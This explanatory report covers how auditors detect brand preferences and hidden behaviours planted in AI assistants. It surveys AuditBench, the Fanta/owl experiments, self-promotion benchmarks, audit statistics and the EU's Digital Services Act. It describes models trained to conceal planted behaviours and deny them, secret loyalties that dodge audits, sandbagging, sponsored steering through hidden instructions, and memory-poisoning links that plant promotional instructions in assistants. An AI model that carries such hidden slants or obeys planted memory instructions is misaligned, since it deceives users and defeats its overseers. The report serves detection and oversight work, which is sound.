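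Testing whether a shift in a model's preference between two prepared sentences carries over to ordinary recommendations may not require new training runs. Zhang and colleagues planned to release 105 saved models, covering seven versions of the training data, five sizes and three stages of training. Someone could ask the models altered to favour certain products 50 open questions about printers, cars and streaming services, then compare how often they mention those products with how often same-sized models altered only to write gibberish after a trigger phrase do. The gibberish models could stand in for clean ones because, without the phrase, they wrote no more gibberish than clean models did. All the models had only about 5% of a full pretraining run, so some answers would be poor, but the comparison would still show whether the shift carries over.

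## Tests of detection on models with planted preferences

If an auditor reports that somebody planted a preference for Velmo in a commercial assistant such as ChatGPT, nobody outside the company can check whether the report is right. Researchers who want to know how well auditing works therefore plant a preference or habit in a model themselves. They give the model to an auditor who doesn't know what they planted, and count how often the auditor finds it.

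A complete test would also include untouched models. Without them, an auditor who reported tampering in every model would get a perfect score despite being unable to tell tampered models from untouched ones.

### AuditBench and its 14 hidden behaviours

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, showed up in most conversations. Others appeared only in certain circumstances. For instance, some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and treated everyone else normally. None of the 14 behaviours concerned a consumer product. The closest was self-promotion, in which the model slanted summaries in its own favour.

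The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers instructed it to identify the planted behaviour, so it did not have to establish whether one existed. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. They ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

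| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of conversations in which the model wrote the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Batches of replies that the agent's helper had started | 51.6% |
| Control over the model's internals, used to push it towards honesty | 22.3% |

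For the three batch tools, a second AI model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, it succeeded about as often as with chat alone.

Five tools gave access to the model's internals by reading or changing the numbers it computes while it writes. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the easiest group of models, but lowered it on the hardest group. The tool that pushed models towards honesty did worst because it led them to report faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. The problem may lie more in the technique than in the idea, since Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) report in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* that a more selective version doubled the discovery rate on the same benchmark.

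The batch tools don't need the model's internals, but they need a connection that lets the auditor write the start of the model's reply or switch off the chat format. ChatGPT's website allows neither. The 35.5% for chat alone is therefore the closest figure for an outsider questioning a consumer assistant, and that outsider would also lack the hint that there is something to find.

The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. Averaged over all tools, it ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group to 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

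Detection also depended on how often the behaviour appeared. Flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond were visible in ordinary answers, and the agent reliably found them by chatting. It rarely discovered the special treatment of Anthropic researchers, because it had no reason to pose as one. When the agent could have the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

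Newer tools are designed to make the model describe its own hidden behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on with hundreds of models whose planted behaviours they knew, then attached it to the AuditBench models. The agent succeeded in 59% of its investigations with this add-on, compared with 53% with the next-best tool in their test. Sheshadri and colleagues have corrected an error in some of their models and now report 58.0% for their best tool, so the real improvement may be small. *WaXup* (2026) describes a way of training such add-ons that produces correct self-descriptions more often. Both methods require a copy of the model itself.

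### A planted preference for Fanta

Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, tested detection with a real brand. They made one version of Llama 3.2 3B favour Fanta among soft drinks and another favour owls among animals. They chose Fanta because it wasn't already one of the original model's favourites. Llama 3.2 3B is far smaller than the models behind commercial assistants.

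The researchers measured how well hidden each preference was with two rates:

preference rate = answers that name Fanta ÷ answers to 50 questions about soft drinks

leakage rate = answers that name Fanta ÷ answers to 60 questions about other subjects

The Fanta model had a preference rate of 50%, but its leakage rate was no higher than normal. A user would soon see Fanta when asking about soft drinks, but would notice nothing unusual when asking about holidays or recipes.

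Two AI auditors, the AuditBench agent and Petri, then questioned the models in 30 separate sessions each. Petri normally looks for harmful behaviour, so the researchers instead told it that the model had a hidden preference and advised it to ask many short, unconnected questions, such as "Pick one." Neither auditor was told that the preference was for a drink or an animal, and a session counted as a success only if the auditor named Fanta or owls. Petri found the Fanta preference in 33% of its sessions, and the AuditBench agent found it in 17%.

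### Making the preference easier to see

Talaei and colleagues' method doesn't question the suspect model directly. It builds a rough copy in which the preference is more obvious:

1. The auditor obtains the suspect model and its base model, the version from before the suspected tampering.
2. The auditor attaches a small add-on to the base model. It works like a short hidden instruction in front of every prompt, except that it consists of adjustable numbers instead of words. There are about 4 million of these, compared with 3 billion in the model.
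3. Using 5,000 everyday requests that have nothing to do with the preference, the auditor trains the add-on until the base model's next-word probabilities are as close as possible to the suspect's. The base model itself doesn't change.
4. Petri or another auditor questions the base model with the add-on attached.

The training in step 3 reduces a measure of mismatch:

mismatch = sum over all possible next words of p × log(p ÷ q)

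Here p is the probability the suspect assigns to a word and q is the probability the copy assigns to it. The mismatch is zero when p and q are equal for every word. It can reveal a preference that never appears in the text. If the suspect gives "Fanta" a 0.2% chance and the copy gives it 0.1%, neither is likely to write the word, but the difference still adds to the mismatch.

The copy mentions Fanta where the planted model would not, because the add-on is too small to imitate the planted model fully. According to Talaei and colleagues, the planted model differs from its base by a consistent push towards Fanta and by many small, scattered changes that cancel the push when the conversation is about something else. The add-on has room for the push but not for most of those changes.

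The measurements fit this explanation. In the owl model, the eight strongest patterns of change contained 86% of the push towards owl-related words but only 51% of the total change. The add-on worked best when it took up the space of 16 tokens, and less well at 4 or 64. A full-size copy named Fanta in 74% of its answers about soft drinks, but Petri identified the preference in only 47% of sessions, probably because this copy had also learned to hide it.

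| Model and preference | Auditor | Success on the suspect model | Success on the small copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Fanta | Petri | 33% | 100% |
| Llama, Fanta | AuditBench agent | 17% | 67% |
| Llama, owls | Petri | 37% | 70% |
| Llama, owls | AuditBench agent | 13% | 30% |
| Qwen, Fanta | Petri | 8% | 47% |
| Qwen, owls | Petri | 12% | 40% |

The gain for Fanta on Llama is far too large to be due to chance. The AuditBench agent's 17-point gain on owls is less certain, because the margin of error with 30 sessions each is about 20 points. On Qwen, another small open model, Petri still missed both preferences more often than it found them.

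Further training on maths problems hardly weakened the owl preference, and Petri still found it in 28 of 30 sessions with the copy. Graf and colleagues' largest models, by contrast, lost most of their planted preference in fine-tuning, but those researchers planted it differently and tested it with prepared answers.

The method's main limitation is that it requires access to both the base model and the adapted model. A company that pays a contractor to adapt an open model has both and could run this test, but someone auditing ChatGPT from outside has neither. If the planted text was already in the pretraining data, even the developer may have no clean earlier version for comparison. Talaei and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well on preferences planted in other ways, including through poisoned data.

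### False alarms

Neither study measures how often its auditors would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none. All 56 AuditBench models had a planted behaviour, and the agent could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. Talaei and colleagues report results only for models with a planted preference.

In about 25% of sessions, however, the auditor reported a preference for nuclear energy, which nobody had planted. Petri found the real Fanta preference in 33% of sessions before the researchers made the copy, so an auditor who didn't already know which preference was real would have had trouble telling. Petri's instructions may have encouraged such errors by stating that a preference existed.

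Running more sessions makes a false detection more likely if a single positive report counts as a detection. At a false-report rate of 25% per session, the chance of at least one false report in ten independent sessions is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. Talaei and colleagues therefore look at how often separate sessions report the same preference.

The copying method could also expose preferences that are real but unintended. It amplifies the most consistent difference between two versions of a model, and ordinary training also creates such differences. For example, comparing one of Parikh's models before and after preference optimization might reveal a preference for Brooks that nobody planted. Testing the method on models changed only by ordinary training would show how often this happens.

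Shenoy and colleagues give a false-alarm rate for one behaviour, sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. With their add-on, 33.0% of responses from two models that sandbagged contained a report of something like it, compared with 15.8% of responses from models with other planted behaviours. If one model in ten sandbagged and these rates held, only about 19% of such reports would come from a model that sandbagged (0.1 × 33.0% ÷ (0.1 × 33.0% + 0.9 × 15.8%)). Planted brand preferences may be much rarer than one in ten, so even a fairly accurate test could produce mostly false alarms.

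### Models that promote their makers

The most obvious brand to suspect an assistant of favouring is its maker's. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) included an early test for this among 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour. An answer counted as biased if it made the chatbot's own company, model or product seem better, for example when a model from Meta ranked Meta's Llama first among chatbots. Across 14 models, all now old, the rate of biased answers averaged 29%, ranging from 1% for Mistral 7B to 64% for GPT-4.

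Kran and colleagues conclude that some models are explicitly designed to favour their makers' products, but their test can't establish that. It didn't use models with planted preferences, so there was no known answer to check the results against. GPT-4 was also one of the strongest models of its time, so an impartial judge might have praised it too.

Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, deal with this problem by using models from unconnected companies as a comparison:

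bias = how often a model picks its maker's service − how often unconnected models pick the same service

Researchers asked 13 models to write programs that needed an outside service, such as cloud storage. In one messaging task, every model chose Google's service except Amazon's models, which chose Amazon's. Google's models score zero for bias on this task because the unconnected models made the same choice, whereas a simple count would make Google's models look biased. Across 20 such tasks, six of the ten models with a connected service favoured it significantly, by up to 18.8 percentage points. When models built a whole program of ten files, the largest bias was 39.2 points.

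Outside programming, the results are mixed. Lehr and colleagues had models rate job candidates and software connected with one of two AI companies, and in 20 of 24 tests the models favoured the company that matched the identity they had been given. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models responded to a post that tagged an AI company by estimating how likely it was that language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2% higher when the post tagged Anthropic, GPT-5.5's didn't change when it tagged OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 3.9% lower when it tagged Google.

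The models that grade the answers could be biased as well. In DarkBench, Gemini found less brand bias in answers from its own model family than the other two judges did. Finke and Casper tested for this kind of bias in their study of corporate controversies and found none.

### One suspect brand or a blind search

An auditor who already suspects a preference for Fanta has a much easier task than Petri had. The model with the planted preference named Fanta in half of its answers about soft drinks, so the chance that ten of those answers would all omit it is about 0.1%. Petri first had to select soft drinks as a topic, and then detect that Fanta came up too often.

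A blind search also produces more false alarms. Suppose an auditor compares brands' mention rates in a suspect model and a clean one, using a test that wrongly flags 5% of unchanged brands. An auditor who tests a single brand runs a 5% risk of a false alarm, but one who tests 200 should expect about ten false alarms even if nobody has tampered with the model.

A stricter test can prevent this, but it needs more answers. An auditor who suspects one brand needs about 200 independent answers from each model to have an 80% chance of noticing that the brand's mention rate has doubled from 10% to 20%. Testing 200 brands while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% raises the number to about 515 from each model for every type of product.

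Preferences that appear only in rare conditions are even harder to detect. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that auditors who could only question the model rarely detected a narrow planted loyalty unless they knew whom it served, and often missed it even then.

Suppose an assistant normally names Velmo in 20% of its answers about vacuums, but somebody has made it always name Velmo to shoppers who mention asthma. If 1% of shoppers mention asthma, Velmo's overall mention rate rises only to 0.99 × 20% + 0.01 × 100%, or 20.8%. Measuring that difference to within 0.8 points would take about 19,000 answers from the suspect model and as many from a clean one. But an auditor who suspected both Velmo and the asthma condition could ask ten questions that mention asthma. If the assistant named Velmo every time, this would be very unlikely to be chance,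 since at the normal rate it would happen about once in ten million attempts.

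## How an auditor could check a deployed assistant

An outside auditor of ChatGPT has no untouched copy of the model to compare it with. The nearest substitutes are the assistant's own earlier answers, older versions of its model and other companies' assistants. With these, an auditor can establish whether a brand's mention rate has changed and narrow down where the change came from. To show that somebody caused the change on purpose, the auditor usually needs other evidence, such as a contract or a hidden instruction.

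Suppose Tarn complains that ChatGPT has begun to favour Velmo. An auditor could investigate in six steps. Researchers have used most of them separately, but no study has tested the whole procedure.

1. Before collecting new answers, write down the questions, the number of runs, the rule for counting a mention and the statistical test.
2. Save every answer in full, with its date, model version, country and settings.
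3. Compare Velmo's mention rate with its rate in earlier answers, in answers from older versions of the model and on other assistants.
4. Run the same questions on the same day with search on and with search off.
5. Give the model identical product pages under Velmo's name and under other names, and see whether the ranking changes.
6. Read the pages that the assistant retrieved, including those it didn't cite.

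### Fixing the plan and keeping the answers

An auditor who checks 1,000 brands on three assistants, with search on and off, has 6,000 comparisons to choose from. An auditor who chooses which one to report after seeing the results can easily report a difference that arose by chance, without meaning to mislead anyone.

An auditor may still have to make compromises for practical reasons, and should disclose them. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026), an audit of restaurant, cafe and bar recommendations, limited Claude to two searches per run to save money. The researchers set this limit before their main round of data collection. Claude used both searches in 97.6% of its runs in that round, so the limit mattered, and the researchers also repeated the analysis without Claude.

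They logged the time and model version of every run, but the version isn't always available on a consumer website. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used ChatGPT without logging in, the site didn't show which model was answering. ChatGPT named GPT-5.6 Luna when asked, but they couldn't verify this. They saved the displayed page, screenshots and the data sent to the browser, which included search activity. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) warns that companies make many updates silently, so even a known version name doesn't guarantee that the model stayed the same.

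Keeping the full answers also lets the auditor recount the brands later. The software that finds brand names makes mistakes. In the Milan audit, Monaco and colleagues checked 30 answers by hand and found that 96% of the extracted names were correct. If the auditor used one program in March and a better one in September, Velmo's rate could rise just because the new program recognises more spellings. Running the same program on both sets of answers avoids this.

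The questions should resemble those of ordinary shoppers, because a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test queries and send them to a different model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes this risk and offers a way to check whether a service runs the model it claims to run. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the service and several from a trusted copy of the model, scores them all, and notes where the service's answer ranks among the others. If the two models are the same, these ranks should be spread evenly from lowest to highest. The auditor must be able to run a copy of the model, so the test could expose an unannounced change in a shopping assistant built on an open model such as Llama, but not in ChatGPT.

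### Comparing two periods

Suppose ChatGPT named Velmo in 30% of the answers saved in March, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a rise to 40% by September. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none (the 5% level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). The number of independent answers needed in each period is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.60)]² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 356

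Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, and 0.35 is the average of the two rates. Detecting a rise of 5 points instead of 10 would take roughly four times as many answers.

Repeating questions raises this number. With ten runs per question, a ρ of 0.5 and new questions in each period, the design effect is 5.5, which brings the total to about 1,960 answers per period.

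Asking the same questions in both periods requires far fewer answers, because a question that makes Velmo more likely to be named does so in both March and September. About 180 answers per period are enough, at the same ρ, to tell whether the average on those particular questions changed. But the result may not apply to other questions. Suppose the whole rise comes from one question in ten, on which ChatGPT goes from never naming Velmo to always naming it. The auditor then needs roughly 70 questions to show that the rise extends beyond the ones asked, however many times each is repeated. About 360 questions, asked once in each period, would be a safe choice for both purposes.

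A rise between March and September could come from the model, the web or the product around the model. If OpenAI still offers the March version through its API, the auditor can isolate the model's effect by asking both versions on the same day. For example, the old version with search on might have named Velmo in 30% of answers in March and 31% in September, while the new version names it in 40%. The change of model would then account for 9 of the 10 points. Some developers put a date in the version name, which helps the auditor tell versions apart. *Invisible to the Machine* used a version of GPT-5.2 dated 11 December 2025.

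An auditor comparing Velmo's rise with search on and search off has to test whether the two changes differ from each other. Finding that the rise is statistically significant only with search on is not enough, because the two changes may be the same size, with one just missing the threshold. If the rate goes from 30% to 40% with search on and stays at 30% with search off, this test takes about 680 independent answers in each of the four groups, nearly twice as many per group as a simple comparison of two periods.

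### Testing many brands at once

If no one has complained about a particular brand, an auditor might check all 1,000 brands in the saved answers for changes in how often they are recommended. Even if none has changed, testing each brand at the 5% level will flag about 50. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction (1995) reduces these false positives by making the test stricter as the number of brands grows.

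It starts from each brand's p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the brand's true rate hadn't changed. The auditor sorts the brands from the smallest p-value to the largest and gives each a limit:

limit = rank in the list ÷ number of brands × 5%

The auditor then finds the last brand in the list whose p-value is within its limit, and reports that brand and every brand above it. The table shows the top of an invented list of 1,000 brands, in which the p-values of all brands below the fourth also exceed their limits.

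| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | 0.00012 | 0.00010 |
| 3 | 0.00014 | 0.00015 |
| 4 | 0.00090 | 0.00020 |

The auditor reports three brands. The second exceeds its own limit but is included because the third is within its limit. Over many such audits, false alarms will make up at most 5% of the reported brands on average.

This guarantee holds for independent tests and some dependent ones, but it may not hold exactly here because brands compete for space in the same answers. The auditor can check by repeatedly swapping the March and September labels at random within each question and rerunning the whole analysis. Shuffling removes any real change between the months, so about 95% of shuffles should produce no reported changes.

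If Velmo is the only one of the 1,000 brands that changed, detecting its rise from 30% to 40% now takes about 1,090 independent answers per period instead of 356. An auditor who starts with a complaint about Velmo should therefore make Velmo the main test and search the other 999 brands separately. The auditor should then use new answers to retest any brand found in that search.

Monaco and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for their larger groups of tests. For the few main hypotheses in their experiment with swapped names, they used the stricter Holm correction, which limits the chance of even one false positive.

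### Where the change appears

Once a rise has passed these tests, the conditions in which it appears suggest where to look for its cause.

| Where Velmo's rate rises | Likely cause | Innocent explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only with search on | The pages that the assistant finds | Reviewers liked a new Velmo, or the search engine changed its ranking | Who published the pages that name Velmo, and when |
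| With search off, after a model update | Training | Velmo became better known before the new training data ends | Whether other companies' new models changed in the same way |
| In one account | Saved memory | The user once told the assistant that they own a Velmo | The saved memories, then the same questions with memory off |
| In the app but not through the API | The product's hidden instructions, or paid placement | The app uses a different model version or search tool | Whether brands that don't advertise changed too |

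If a rise appears only when search is on, the auditor should read the pages the assistant retrieved as well as those it cited. ChatGPT's API lists both, so an auditor can look for pages about Velmo that appeared between March and September and check whether their publishers have ties to the company. Gemini's API lists only the pages linked to the answer, so its evidence is less complete.

Other assistants are an imperfect comparison here because they use different websites. In the Dutch test by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the websites that ChatGPT and Gemini cited for the same question overlapped by only 5.4% on average, and in 76.7% of comparisons they had none in common. One new magazine test could therefore raise Velmo's rate on ChatGPT but not on Gemini. Licensing agreements can also make rates differ between assistants. OpenAI and Google both have deals that give them live access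 to Reddit, but OpenAI also has one with Axel Springer, the publisher of Politico and Business Insider.

After a model update, a rise in recommendations with search off is harder to explain, since outsiders can't see the training data. The test with identical pages can help. If the new version ranks a page higher under Velmo's name than the old version did, the model's response to the name has changed. If the name makes no more difference than before, the model may have become more likely to bring Velmo up. Neither result shows whether planted text or ordinary training caused the rise.

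### A difference between the app and the API

Assistants can answer differently in the app and through the API even where nobody is selling anything, so a brand that does better in the app does not necessarily have a secret deal. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far assistants accepted pseudo-scientific claims. GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the website, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the website. One Grok model scored similarly by both routes in November 2025, but in another round it scored about 75 through the API, while many of its website scores were zero.

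*Challenges of Auditing* (2026) notes that researchers can't fully reproduce companies' apps through an API because the companies don't document all the settings. In the Dutch test, ChatGPT showed more manufacturers' websites as sources through the API and more technology magazines on its own website. A brand that does well in magazine tests could benefit on the website without paying anyone.

Hidden instructions can make an assistant promote a product. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier study in which Wu and colleagues gave 23 models instructions that gently encouraged them to recommend a sponsored flight. Most of the models recommended it, although it cost about twice as much. The 2026 paper reports that users of twelve models could defeat such steering with a short request for a table. An auditor who asks only for comparison tables might therefore miss sponsored recommendations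 that ordinary shoppers receive.

### Instructions planted in saved memory

Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) documents real attempts to influence what assistants recommend. Over 60 days, the company's security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic. They found 50 different instructions meant to plant a promotional message in the assistant's saved memory, such as one to remember a company as a trusted source. Many were hidden behind buttons that offered an AI summary of a page. The instructions came from 31 real businesses, one of which sold security products. The businesses were in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services.

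This is good evidence that companies tried, but much weaker evidence that they succeeded. Microsoft writes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours. It doesn't report how many users clicked or how much any company's mention rate rose. Its story of a finance chief who signs a large contract after such a click is invented. Microsoft also sells the email security software that the article recommends for finding these links.

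A tracker that asks its questions in fresh sessions would probably have missed the planted messages, because they sit in individual users' accounts. The researchers found them by reading links rather than by counting recommendations. The wording of the links also showed what the companies wanted, which a mention rate could not have shown.

If a user suspects their account is affected, an auditor can start with the list of saved memories, which most assistants show in their settings. The auditor should copy any suspicious entry, run the questions, delete the entry and run them again. If Velmo appears in 18 of 20 answers before the deletion and 6 of 20 afterwards, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, and the entry probably caused it. The auditor still has to find out how the entry got there, because the user may have asked the assistant to remember Velmo and forgotten.

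### Advertising and the independence of answers

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI states that ads do not influence the answers, always carry a label and appear separately from them. Ads are shown to users of the Free and Go plans but not the Plus, Pro or business plans. OpenAI chooses them by the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's earlier responses to ads. In *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), which announced ads in 31 more countries, OpenAI repeated that ads do not influence the answers.

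OpenAI's advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, according to *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026). Revenue on that scale is a good reason to check the promise, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has broken it.

An auditor could track Velmo's mention rate in the ChatGPT app before and after it starts to advertise there, and compare it with the rates of similar brands that don't. Velmo may also launch a wider campaign at the same time, which could raise its rate by generating more reviews and news coverage. If the rate rises just as much through the API, where there are no ads, the wider campaign is the more likely cause. Comparing free and paid plans is less reliable, since the plans may differ in more than their ads.

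The counting software can also create a false result. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite work by Lurie and colleagues in which product questions were the most likely to bring up ads, in 10–14% of sessions. If Velmo's ads appeared on 10% of the pages, a program that searched the whole page for brand names could add up to 10 percentage points to Velmo's mention rate, even though the answers hadn't changed. A scraper without an account, however, might record no ads at all, because OpenAI began its ad test with logged-in adults.

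### What access the law gives auditors

An auditor can't see hidden instructions or advertising contracts from an assistant's answers alone, so may need data from the company. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on designated online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users. *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, a European Commission press release of 31 August 2026, adds ChatGPT to this group and sets a deadline of January 2027 for it to comply. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. Its new duties include a yearly audit by an outside firm, a public archive of ads and access to data for approved researchers. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

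The ad archive would help with the test described above, because the law requires it to list who placed each ad and when it ran. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two other ways to get data. Vetted researchers can request data under Article 40(4) to study "systemic risks", the broad harms that the largest services have to assess. Researchers without this vetting, including those at nonprofits, have a right under Article 40(12) to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface.

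A study of brand preferences would have to concern one of these systemic risks. The Commission's summary lists illegal content, minors, well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security, but not the unfair treatment of companies. The study would probably fit best under consumer protection, which the DSA names among the fundamental rights. A researcher who suspects hidden advertising would therefore have a stronger case than a vacuum maker who wants to know why ChatGPT recommends a rival.

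It is also unclear how far the access extends to answers given without a search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web, and OpenAI's reported figure of 159.1 million monthly EU users counts users of ChatGPT search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission itself can investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems where applicable. If the law is read narrowly, researchers might learn which pages ChatGPT retrieved about vacuums but not why the model favours Velmo when it answers from memory.

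AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit group, is already using the vetted route to study whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking visits away from news sites. For a brand audit, the most useful records would be dated copies of the assistant's hidden instructions, a log of model updates and the full lists of retrieved pages. Monaco and colleagues advise regulators to look at the brands named in the text of an answer as well as the links.

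Assistants below the EU threshold don't have these duties, although Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* predicts that the decision will matter to any assistant that searches the web. Consumer law applies to assistants of any size. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and the US Federal Trade Commission Act both prohibit misleading advertising. The directive also bans undisclosed payments for higher rankings in search results, but it is uncertain whether a chatbot's recommendation counts as a search result.

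Public authorities enforce these laws, and an auditor's main role is to bring them evidence. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues advise collecting it from the consumer website, because people don't normally shop through an API. If Tarn complained to a regulator with only API answers, OpenAI could reply that no shopper had seen those answers.
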